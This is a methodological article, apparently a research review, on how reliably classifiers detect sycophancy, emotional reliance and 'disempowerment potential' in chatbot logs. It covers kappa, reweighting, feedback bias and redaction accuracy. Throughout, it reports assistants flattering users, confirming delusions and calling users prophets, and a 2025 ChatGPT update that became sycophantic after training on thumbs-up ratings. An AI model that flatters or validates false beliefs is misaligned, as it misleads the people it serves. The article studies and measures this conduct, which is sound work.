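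The human labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with their majority label at 0.57. Moore and colleagues call these figures comparable, but agreement with a majority should normally be higher than agreement between individuals, so the model probably did somewhat worse than another trained person would have. Both figures pool all 28 descriptions, from romantic interest to violent thoughts, so neither is an error rate for sycophancy.

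The team also defined sycophancy broadly. Over 70 percent of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but one of the six forms is summarising what the user said to signal understanding. More than a third of the chatbots' messages did this, and a reply can do it without any undeserved praise. The labellers and the model also had only the three preceding messages as context for each label. If the nurse had mentioned the competition before those messages, nothing in that context would have shown that the praise was undeserved, and the labellers and the model could have agreed on the wrong label.

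For two of the most serious labels, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed messages in their results. This removes the false flags but does not show how many messages the model missed.

Karnam and colleagues also had people label replies. They used GPT-4o to label whether ChatGPT presented itself as human, for example by claiming to have feelings. When they checked 50 donated conversations, GPT-4o was right 83 percent of the time. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.97 on this label, so they agreed almost perfectly about what counted, and most of the model's errors can't be put down to an ambiguous category. Karnam and colleagues argue that people found the study's labels almost as hard as the model did, because the annotators' kappas were close to the model's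 accuracy, but kappa and accuracy are on different scales.

### How public logs differ from private ones

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million chats, and found that both differed markedly from Claude's traffic. A large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more messages that tested what a model could or would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Coding was common in all three, making up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in the public collections. A flattery classifier could have excellent specificity on WildChat partly because image prompts contain almost nothing to mistake for flattery.

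WildChat conversations are also shorter, averaging 1.7 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply), while the histories donated to Karnam and colleagues average 6.0. Those donors had to be regular users, with at least 100 conversations over 90 days, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because WildChat users who met the same conditions averaged 2.6 turns. A classifier that reads the last ten messages would see nearly all of a typical WildChat conversation, so testing it on WildChat would rarely show what it misses when the start of a long conversation is cut off.

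The first WildChat release is also old. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), it covers April 2023 to May 2024, and its replies come mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Assistants have since changed how they write. In the donated histories, the share of ChatGPT replies that GPT-4o labelled as human-like rose from about 30 percent in mid-2024 to about 60 percent by late 2025, when the data end. Even allowing for errors in those labels, a classifier that rarely mistakes the plainer replies of 2023 for flattery might often mistake warmer, more recent replies for it.

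*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* kept only English conversations from WildChat and dropped immediate refusals, attempts to get around a model's rules, and explicit or unclassifiable chats. These filters suited the study's purpose, but a validation set built the same way would omit material that private traffic contains.

It is also hard to tell how many people a WildChat sample represents. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which repeated an analysis of private Bing Copilot logs on WildChat, had to identify users by scrambled IP addresses and warns that this is much less reliable than using accounts. It also found huge, unexplained spikes in daily conversations later in the data. If many test conversations come from one person or automated script, the effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations.

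Weighting the WildChat results to match the topics and lengths of private conversations would correct for some of these differences, but it can't add what the public log lacks, such as spoken conversations or replies from this year's assistant. In the donated histories, GPT-4o labeled 35 percent of spoken turns and 14 percent of other turns as ones where people were treating ChatGPT as a companion.

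### A label that did badly on donated chats

In *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people recruited through Clickworker, a platform for paid online tasks. A program on each donor's device removed names and contact details before upload. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) assesses the safety of the assistant's answers to the same group of donors.

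To test their classifiers, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew about 50 conversations per country. One of them labelled the conversations without seeing the model's answers, and 194 remained after they dropped ambiguous cases. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use did well, with a kappa of 0.82. The intent classifier had a kappa of 0.55, and its errors were concentrated in one label, "Expressing". Its recall on that label was 0.78 but its precision was 0.35, so about two thirds of the conversations it labelled as expressive were requests for information or for a task.

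The study's main finding about intent is that expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth of the total. If the measured precision and recall applied to that fifth, the true share would be about 9 percent:

20% × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9.0%

This estimate is rough because precision changes with the base rate and the test contained few expressive conversations. The published recall, precision and overall accuracy are consistent with the classifier finding 7 of 9 expressive conversations, or 14 of 18. Even if there were 18, the true recall could be anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the shares as upper bounds.

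The growth is harder to interpret than the level. One author read 400 of the conversations labelled as expressive and found that nearly all also contained a request, such as a question about a medicine after a description of symptoms. The label may have tracked a rise in people giving personal details when they ask for help, rather than a rise in conversations without a request.

OpenAI's study uses a label with the same name, and it would be easy to assume that its precision is also 0.35. The two classifiers run on the same model but differ in other ways:

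| | Chatterji and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Meaning of "Expressing" | Neither asking for information nor for a task | Sharing emotions, statements or reflections |
| Separate "Other" label | No | Yes |
| Context | Up to ten earlier messages | Previous five turns |
| What receives the label | One message from each conversation | The whole conversation, by majority of its user messages |
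| Who decides the correct label | Plurality of three annotators | One author |

The changed definition alone could explain many of the false flags. A message that describes symptoms and asks about a medicine fits "sharing statements", but it also requests information, so OpenAI's definition would exclude it. The 0.35 therefore doesn't estimate the precision of OpenAI's label, but it does show that a set of labels can have a moderate kappa overall even when one label is mostly wrong. Studies should therefore report precision and recall for each label separately.

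### Blind labelling and asking whether the model was right

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same donated collection to study how much people tell ChatGPT about their health. A Llama model sorted each conversation into one of seven kinds of health disclosure, gave it a risk score and explained its choice in a sentence or two. Zaman and Hoque then reviewed 200 cases and judged the model's label and reasoning correct in 188 of them, or 94 percent.

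These reviewers saw the model's label and an argument for it. Such a review catches clear mistakes, but it encourages people to accept any label they can defend. If a model labels 100 conversations, 80 of them clear and 20 borderline, a person labelling them without seeing its answers might match it on 78 of the clear ones and 10 of the borderline ones, which gives 88 percent agreement. A person shown those same labels with the model's reasons might reject the same two clear mistakes but accept 18 of the 20 borderline labels, which gives 96 percent.

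Flattery has many borderline cases, so the difference could be large. A reader who sees the assistant's reply to the nurse might be unsure whether it was flattering or merely encouraging. That reader would probably agree with the label "flattering" if told that the model chose it because the reply ignored the risk to her savings, but might also agree with "not flattering" if told that the model chose it because she had asked for support in a hard decision.

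When reviewers labelled the same donors' conversations blind, accuracy was 88 percent for purpose and 81 percent for intent, compared with 94 percent without blinding. The blind tests used different labels and a different model, so the gap does not measure the effect of blinding. A research team could measure that effect by deliberately changing some labels, showing them to reviewers and counting how many they accept.

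The 94 percent from Zaman and Hoque's sample is also of little use for estimating how many health disclosures the model missed among the conversations it marked as free of health information, which make up nearly four fifths of the total. They spread the sample across the categories of health disclosure, and they call the figure a precision rate.

Reviewers can check some outputs only by looking at the model's answer. Anthropic's reviewers had to see Clio's summaries to judge whether they matched the conversations, because many different summaries could be accurate. With a fixed list of labels, reviewers can always label conversations blind, without seeing the model's answer, and this takes only a little more time.

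### Twenty-five classifiers for emotion

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied private conversations alongside conversations shared with consent to learn how often people use ChatGPT for emotional reasons and how this relates to their well-being (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, drawing on published research and on conversations from earlier safety testing.

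Five classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for something more specific, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name. Twelve of these run on the user's messages, six on the assistant's and two on a pair of messages. Each specific classifier runs only if a related broad one returns yes. Otherwise, its result counts as no.

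In the version that labels messages one at a time, a single flagged message flags the whole conversation. Phang and colleagues point out that this produces more false flags in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of replies independently, it will wrongly flag about 5 percent of conversations with five replies and 45 percent of those with 60. Heavy users who have longer conversations would then seem more emotional even if they were not. The team ran a separate analysis to adjust for length, and for the private ChatGPT conversations it gave the classifier the whole conversation at once.

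Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples. They report no sensitivity or specificity in their main account of the method. They ran the classifiers on more than three million private conversations that no one read. They acknowledge that individual labels may be wrong and treat the results as a description of broad patterns.

They also compared the labels with a survey. Among about 400 respondents who wrote mostly in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations flagged for emotional content. This evidence is useful because it comes from the users themselves rather than the text of their conversations. It suggests that the classifiers respond to something real but doesn't show how often they are wrong. A classifier that flagged twice as many conversations as it should could produce the same pattern. Flattery would be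 harder to check with a survey, since the nurse may sincerely believe that the praise was deserved.

For the other half of the study, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The 981 who finished had explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data, and they produced 31,857 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voice personalities, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers also knew the participants' ages and how lonely they had felt beforehand, which they could not learn from the private logs.

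Consent also let the researchers examine the conversations closely, which Phang and colleagues list as an advantage of such a trial, but the main results come from running the same classifiers on the trial's conversations. If people had labeled a few hundred of these conversations blind, their labels would have given error rates for every classifier that flags more than a handful of conversations.

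Those error rates might not have applied to private use. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. In the trial, the classifiers for the assistant's messages flagged text more often than either voice. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice when they can, whereas trial participants were assigned text or voice. They also think that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use. Most participants aimed mainly to meet the daily minimum.

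Heavy emotional use was concentrated in a small group of people in both halves of the study, so a trial of 981 participants will contain few of them. If 1 percent of users receive most of the harmful flattery, the trial would include about ten of those users, and a classifier's measured sensitivity would depend heavily on how the assistant happened to flatter them.

### Who agrees, and what they write

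Every way of obtaining consent selects particular kinds of people. WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody knows their ages or occupations. Karnam and colleagues' donors were 61 percent male, and half lived in the United States. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors were mostly young people who do paid tasks online, and many were students. Moore and colleagues' participants had been harmed, many came from a support group, and the team excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Those logs are a good source of severe sycophancy but contain little of the ordinary friendliness needed to measure specificity, so a classifier could score well on them and still wrongly flag thousands of harmless private conversations.

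Donors may also leave out the conversations that matter most. Before exporting her history, the nurse might delete the conversation that persuaded her to spend her savings and keep the ones about recipes and travel plans. Consent forms give people reasons to be careful. The one described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that some risk to confidentiality remained and that donated histories could not be deleted later because the researchers kept no link between the data and the donor.

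People may write differently when they know others may read their messages. Karnam and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer donated histories to WildChat, since most donors wrote their messages before anyone asked for them. WildChat's shorter conversations fit that argument, although people may also use an unfamiliar website just for quick questions. *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that WildChat's set-up gives people an incentive to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Both effects could occur at once if cautious visitors leave out personal details while others come for purposes they would not want linked to their own account. The log would then contain too much extreme material and too few ordinary confidences like the nurse's.

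Donated histories are also difficult to share with other researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publishing theirs as WildChat does, because several years of a person's life events can identify them even without a name. They publish the labels and will let academics apply for access to some of the text. Karnam and colleagues will delete their data within three years of the project's end. A company that tested its classifier on such a collection might be unable to test a later version on the same conversations.

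To check how unusual its consenting users are, a company could invite a random sample of users to let staff read their conversations, then run the classifier on everyone invited, including those who refused. Staff would see only totals for those who refused, not their text. If the classifier flagged 6 percent of conversations from people who agreed and 11 percent from people who refused, the two groups would clearly differ, and error rates measured on the first might not hold for the second. Equal rates would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because a group with more flattery and fewer false flags could have the same flag rate.

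## Conversations and ratings that users submit as feedback

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the company gets a rating and, under current terms, may keep the conversation. People can then read real transcripts without opening other users' chats. The rating is also a rough measure of how the conversation went, and it comes from the user rather than a model.

### What a click sends

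Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates a rated conversation from the user's identity and does not combine it with the user's other chats. The company may then use the conversation for research, to study user behaviour and to train models. Its privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, says only that the company "may" store the conversation, so researchers can't assume that every rated chat is available.

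OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that when a user submits a rating, OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. It is less clear whether staff may read that conversation. OpenAI lets authorised staff view content to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and neither help page explains whether submitting a rating overrides the opt-out from staff viewing.

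If the nurse clicks thumbs-up under the reply that called her plan inspired, a reader could see the praise, her admission about the competition and what she wrote about her savings. That is enough to judge whether the reply was flattery. But most users who receive such a reply may never rate it.

### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which tested its classifiers on feedback conversations and then ran them on ordinary chats that nobody read. The classifiers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, take moral judgments from the assistant, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. Three scales cover these risks, and four more cover circumstances that could make them worse: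 treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The levels on each scale are none, mild, moderate and severe.

The scale for false beliefs, called reality distortion potential, comes closest to measuring flattery. An assistant that is sycophantic in a few places rates as mild. One that repeatedly validates questionable beliefs, or does so once on a major life decision, rates as moderate. One that confirms delusions or provides fabricated information rates as severe. A reader could defend rating the nurse's conversation as mild, because the assistant gave her only one gushing reply, or as moderate, because she was deciding whether to leave her job.

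The team sampled 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A screener running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 110,233 of them to the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which rated them on all seven scales. When Opus found moderate or severe potential for harm, further classifiers checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

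The study reports severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140. Allowing for sampling error but not labelling errors, the range is about 0.072 to 0.081 percent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers sometimes mislabel conversations and warn against treating the rates as precise.

### What 350 labels can show

To build the validation set, the team ran early versions of the classifiers on feedback conversations and kept those in English. It then chose 50 across the predicted severity levels, deliberately including more that the classifiers had rated severe. One person rated all 50 on the seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74 percent of these labels exactly and came within one level on 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, matched 76 percent exactly but came within one level on 90 percent. The team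 chose Opus because more of its ratings were within one level of the person's.

That score counts confusing mild with moderate, or moderate with severe, as a success. The published rates depend on those two distinctions, because some count only severe conversations and others count moderate and severe ones together. A classifier that rated every conversation one level too high, up to the maximum, would score 100 percent while reporting every moderate conversation as severe. One that always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only on severe conversations, so it would score over 99.9 percent on ordinary traffic if the published rate of severe conversations is about right.

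Such errors could easily change the main result. The study analyses 7,200 conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe for reality distortion. It rated 1,140 of them severe, so moderate ratings outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If people would have rated half of those 1,140 conversations moderate, the severe rate would fall from 0.076 to 0.038 percent. The classifier could cause an error of that size by rating fewer than one in ten moderate conversations as severe, and within-one agreement would count all of those mistakes as agreement.

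The 350 labels also come from only 50 conversations, so they are not independent. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula probably gets "none" on every scale, so one easy conversation adds seven correct labels. A model that misunderstands a complicated family dispute may get several scales wrong at once. If the labels were independent, the 74 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 5 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same conversation, the effective sample size is 125 and the margin is about 8 points. If all seven results always agreed, the effective sample size would be 50 and the margin 12 points.

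Only one person labelled the conversations, so the study has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The scales also rest partly on one researcher's views, because during development Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated examples for the researcher to rate until the model classified the boundaries as clear. A second labeller who had not helped to write the scales could have tested whether other people draw the boundaries in the same places.

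### Why the extra severe cases need reweighting

Adding severe cases is sensible, since 50 conversations drawn at random might contain none. But raw error rates from such a sample do not describe feedback conversations as a whole. Suppose a classifier rates 20 of the 50 conversations severe on one scale, and a person agrees with 15 of those and finds one more severe case among the other 30. In the full feedback data, the classifier rates only 0.5 percent of conversations severe. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes changes the results completely:

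| | Raw count from the 50 | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 0.13% |

Sensitivity falls sharply because the one missed case now represents a thirtieth of all the conversations that the classifier did not rate severe. If the person had found no severe case among those 30, the reweighted sensitivity would be 100 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on one conversation, and a team would have to read many more conversations that its classifier did not rate severe to get a usable figure.

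Sharma and colleagues report agreement without reweighting it, so the 74 percent applies to a deliberately difficult mix of conversations. Agreement on typical feedback could well be higher, since most of those conversations should be easy to rate as "none". Higher overall agreement would still be little evidence of agreement on the severe label, which is so rare that it hardly affects the total.

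### What the screener removed

To test the screener, the team ran both it and the full classifiers on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener removed 12 percent of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It removed a larger share of mild cases, so the remaining conversations overrepresent more serious cases relative to mild ones.

Nobody read these conversations, so the 12 percent measures disagreement between two models. Each removed conversation could be a real case that the screener missed or a false flag that it would have prevented. If all were real cases and ordinary traffic behaved the same way, the true number of moderate and severe cases would be about 14 percent higher than the number that passed. If all were false flags, the screener lost nothing and made the published rates more accurate. The screener passed only about 1,080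 of the 5,000 conversations, so at most about 150 of the removed ones can have had a moderate or severe rating. A person could read all of them in a few days, and the company may use them for research because users submitted them as feedback.

The screener passed about 22 percent of the feedback conversations but only 7 percent of ordinary traffic, so by its criteria, relevant conversations are about three times as common in feedback. Because the two populations differ, error rates measured in one may not hold in the other.

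The classifier's precision would differ between feedback and private traffic even if it handled individual conversations identically in both. Suppose that half of the published 0.076 percent are true severe cases, half are false flags, and the classifier catches every true case. If severe cases were three times as common in feedback, the classifier would correctly flag 0.114 percent of feedback conversations and wrongly flag 0.038 percent. People reading those flags would confirm 75 percent of them, but only 50 percent of the flags in private traffic would be correct.

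### Could false flags explain the whole rate?

A pipeline that wrongly rated 0.076 percent of conversations as severe would produce the study's rate even if no conversation contained severe reality distortion. The validation set is far too small to rule this out. Even if all 50 conversations had been free of severe distortion and the classifier had rated none of them severe, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would still be 6 percent by the rule of three.

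Screening makes the requirement less strict. The full classifier rated only the 7.35 percent of conversations that passed the screener, so its false-positive rate on those would have to be about 1 percent for false flags to account for the entire published rate. To show that false flags make up no more than about a tenth of that rate, people would need to read about 3,000 screened conversations that contain no severe distortion and find none wrongly flagged. Without the screener, they would need to read about 39,000.

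The screener's protection depends on where the full classifier makes mistakes. The screener prevents errors on programming questions by removing those questions first, but if the classifier's mistakes come mainly from emotional conversations, most of those mistakes will remain. Sharma and colleagues suggest that screening may reduce false positives but say they did not formally evaluate this.

For the classifiers of actual harm, the team adjusted the instructions until the results matched its own judgment on a handful of real examples from feedback. It then reasoned that few detections in the larger dataset implied a low false-positive rate, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious ones.

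This argument is correct but limited. The main study detected actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations, so false flags can't exceed 0.048 percent of the total. But all of the roughly 720 detections could still be false. A low false-positive rate is reassuring only if it is much lower than the share of conversations flagged. To establish that, someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations, because counting them isn't enough.

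Detections are also rare partly because these classifiers run on so few conversations. The classifier for actual reality distortion ran only on the roughly 7,200 conversations in which another classifier had found moderate or severe potential for it, so 720 detections would be one in ten. It could therefore wrongly flag nearly a tenth of those conversations and still flag fewer than one in 2,000 overall.

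The argument is stronger for actual value judgment distortion, because the study detected no cases among about 7,900 candidates. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate on such conversations is probably below 0.04 percent. But a classifier that missed every real case would also have detected none, and the team had found no real example to test theirs on.

### Evidence from the cluster summaries

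At least some of the study's severe labels are probably correct, if its cluster summaries are even roughly accurate. One summary describes assistants that treated users' accounts of stalking and surveillance as proven, and another describes assistants that told users they were prophets or divine beings.

They do not show how many. The quotations in them are illustrative rather than verbatim, so a word such as "CONFIRMED" may not come from any particular conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the descriptions behind the clusters after rating the conversations, and did so separately for each severity level. A conversation wrongly rated severe could therefore get a description that makes the rating seem right. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries were not fully faithful to the transcripts.

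The summaries did expose one clear error. The authority scale was meant to find users who treat the assistant as their superior. Among 539 conversations in its clusters, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the assistant call them "Master" or act as their servant. Anyone who knew the definition could spot the mistake because the summary described the wrong behaviour. If the classifier had only exaggerated the severity of the right behaviour, the summary would probably have looked fine.

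### Who clicks, and when

Anthropic keeps feedback longer than ordinary conversations, which makes it more practical for studying trends. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 feedback conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The team used the same classifiers throughout, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

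A change in who submits feedback could explain some of the increase. If 40 of 1,000 feedback conversations have moderate or severe potential, and a better model leads to 200 fewer complaints about broken code, the same 40 conversations make up 5 percent of the feedback instead of 4 percent. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data are consistent with it. Programming's share of the feedback fell, and the thumbs-up share of ratings rose from 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later.

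The rise also appeared within the topics where disempowerment potential was most common, so a shift between topics can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable users may have started giving feedback. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. The study does not attribute it to any one cause.

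Selection can also distort a classifier's measured error rates. In the nurse's study, suppose 20 percent of the replies that aren't flattering are very warm, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of those but only 1 percent of the plainer ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 4.8 percent. If users are three times as likely to rate a warm reply as a plainer one, warm replies make up 43 percent of the rated replies that aren't flattering, and the false-positive rate measured from the feedback is 9.1 percent.

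With a sensitivity of 85 percent and a flagged rate of 9 percent, the correction formula gives a true rate of 5.2 percent with the right false-positive rate, but slightly below zero with the one from feedback. The company would conclude that every flag was false, when nearly half were correct. A different pattern of clicking could make the estimate too high instead.

The problem arises when whatever makes people click also affects the classifier, as a reply's warmth easily could. Weighting feedback by topic would not fix this, because replies on the same topic can vary widely in warmth.

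### OpenAI's comparison with 60,000 ratings

OpenAI used the ratings themselves to check a classifier that labels a user's next message as showing satisfaction ("good"), dissatisfaction ("bad") or neither ("unknown"). These interaction-quality labels had agreed poorly with human labels (kappa of 0.14), so Chatterji and colleagues compared them with about 60,000 ratings that users gave to a reply before sending their next message. Of those ratings, 86 percent were thumbs-up.

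After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad. After a thumbs-down, it was about equally likely to choose either. Leaving out the unknown labels, 100 rated replies would look roughly like this:

| | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 78 | 8 |
| Thumbs-down | 7 | 7 |

The label clearly reflects some of what users thought, since a "bad" label is much more likely after a thumbs-down. But more than half of the "bad" labels follow a thumbs-up. The label agrees with the rating about 85 percent of the time, slightly less than the 86 percent for a program that always answered "good". Kappa for this table is about 0.39, compared with 0 for that program.

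A mismatch between a user's rating and the classifier's label isn't always a classifier error. A user might give an answer a thumbs-up and then complain that a later step failed. The rating and the next message are separate signs of satisfaction, so neither is a correct label for the other. Chatterji and colleagues also caution that people who both rate a reply and continue the conversation may not represent other users.

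A correlation with ratings is therefore better evidence for the direction of a change than for its size. The study found that good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. If the ratings measured satisfaction perfectly and the error rates in the table applied to all conversations, the actual ratio would have risen from about 1.6 to 2.9. Interactions would still have improved, but there would have been far more bad ones than the published ratios suggest. If the classifier's errors also changed over that year as ChatGPT's style changed, even the direction would be less certain.

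OpenAI published the instructions for the other classifiers but not for this one, so outside researchers can't run it on public conversations to see where it goes wrong.

### When users reward flattery

Ratings are a particularly poor check on a flattery classifier because people may enjoy being flattered. The nurse might give the reply a thumbs-up because it praised her courage. If the company used a thumbs-down as the test of a bad reply, a classifier that correctly flagged this one would appear to be wrong. A worse classifier that flagged only praise excessive enough to annoy people would appear more accurate.

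Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80 percent of feedback conversations overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings may therefore capture only the harm that users have noticed.

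The finding depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose half of the flagged conversations were false flags on warm, useful advice that 95 percent of users liked, and the other half were real cases that 75 percent liked. The flagged group would average 85 percent, above the overall figure, even though users liked the real cases less than average. Blind human labels on a few hundred flagged conversations would show whether the real cases received high ratings. The study also has no ratings of alternative replies, so it can't show that those users would have liked a more cautious answer less.

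OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT made the assistant more sycophantic. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes came at the same time, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, but it is consistent with users rewarding agreement.

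That effect may not carry over fully into training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to prefer them, on 360 synthetic conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. However, the model used to judge the replies sometimes classified them differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

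For flattery, then, the conversation is more useful than its rating. A company could sample thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations separately and have people label them without seeing the rating or the classifier's answer. If it looked for flattery only in the thumbs-down conversations, it would miss the nurse's conversation.

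## Redacted transcripts

People can read feedback conversations in full, but these are only the conversations that users chose to send. Redaction could let people read ordinary private conversations too, because it removes or replaces the details that identify the user. A classifier or a person can then label the redacted text, and the label depends on what the redaction left in. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT redacted the text before a classifier labelled it. For *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records*, researchers removed the identifiers from 101 psychiatric notes before labelling them by hand.

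### One conversation, redacted four ways

The simplest redaction method is pattern matching, which uses written rules to find text with a fixed format, such as a phone number. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark names, places and dates based on the words around them. A language model can rewrite a whole passage to leave out details that identify someone only in context.

The type of replacement matters too. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes replacing a name with a code from replacing it with another realistic name. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions based partly on real chats, replaces names with roles so readers can still follow the relationships. It also replaces dates with intervals, such as "three days ago", and exact ages with age bands.

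Suppose a man writes to an assistant: "I run the only bakery in Alder Bay. On May 2 I promised my wife Ruth I'd stop texting Claire, my ex-fiancée. On May 4 I texted Claire that I missed her. Ruth is furious. Is she being controlling?" The assistant praises his emotional honesty and agrees that Ruth is controlling. Most readers would call this flattery, because he broke his promise within two days and the assistant ignored that.

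| Method | What remains of the story | Does the flattery label survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers | Everything | Yes |
| Name recognition, with one placeholder for all people and one for all dates | "On DATE I promised my wife PERSON I'd stop texting PERSON, my ex-fiancée. On DATE I texted PERSON that I missed her. PERSON is furious." | Doubtful |
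| Roles and intervals | "I promised my wife I'd stop texting my ex-fiancée. Two days later I texted my ex-fiancée that I missed her. My wife is furious." | Yes |
| Rewriting by a model told to remove anything identifying | "The user and his partner disagree about his contact with a former partner." | No |

In the second version, the man might have texted his wife that he missed her, and the furious person might be his ex-fiancée. The assistant's sympathy would then be reasonable. The fourth version doesn't mention a promise, so a reader has no reason to think the praise was undeserved.

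### How accurate is Privacy Filter?

The 2025 ChatGPT study used a redaction tool called Privacy Filter. Chatterji and colleagues cite only unpublished internal analyses as evidence that it works. In April 2026, OpenAI released a model of the same name that anyone can download and test. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, but it hasn't said whether the 2025 study used the same model, so the accuracy figures published for the released model may not apply to that study.

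The released model labels each word, or piece of a word, with one of eight categories, such as a private person's name, or with none. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which helps it redact whole names and addresses instead of fragments. In the example that OpenAI published with the model, it gives the sender and recipient of an email the same placeholder and redacts the date of a product launch.

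A redaction tool with low recall leaves private details in the text, while one with low precision removes harmless context that a labeller might need. OpenAI (2026) published figures for the model as released, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 benchmarks:

| Test | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic benchmark in six languages | 94% | 98% |
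| OpenAI | Synthetic medical and legal questions | 41% | 80% |
| Uppala | English customer-support messages | 46% | 84% |
| Uppala | Synthetic medical questions | 32% | 82% |

The last three rows partly reflect how the tests count errors. In the medical and legal questions, only details about the person asking count as private, so removing a relative's name is a mistake. Uppala also requires each redaction to start and end in exactly the right place, so a partly redacted address counts as a miss. Even so, OpenAI's detector seems to remove a lot of harmless text outside its best benchmark. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), it removed 11.5 percent of the non-private characters in primary-care text, compared with 0.3 percent for a specialised tool.

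The model also finds some kinds of detail much more easily than others. On the customer-support messages, Uppala reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for people's names and 0.30 for postal addresses. That is a serious weakness for conversations about relationships, which contain many names and few email addresses. In OpenAI's tests, the model caught 92 percent of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home landline number" but 32 percent of those without one. *MemPrivacy* (2026) found the model less reliable on Chinese conversations, where private details are often implicit.

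Benchmark scores also depend on what the benchmark counts as private. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) used a language model to relabel a dataset from the publisher of OpenAI's main benchmark. The model accepted an ambiguous number only if the context showed what it was. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59 to 86 percent of the positive examples were labeled only in the original version. One was a code described as a passport number in a sentence unrelated to passports. Because detectors that do well on benchmarks can still flag too much ordinary text, Hsu and Berlin set their detectors' thresholds using 100,000 real WildChat conversations. A company could do the same with its private chats and publish the share of text removed.

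*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as one layer of protection that doesn't guarantee anonymity. It also warns that excessive redaction can remove context that reviewers need.

### The Bing Copilot logs

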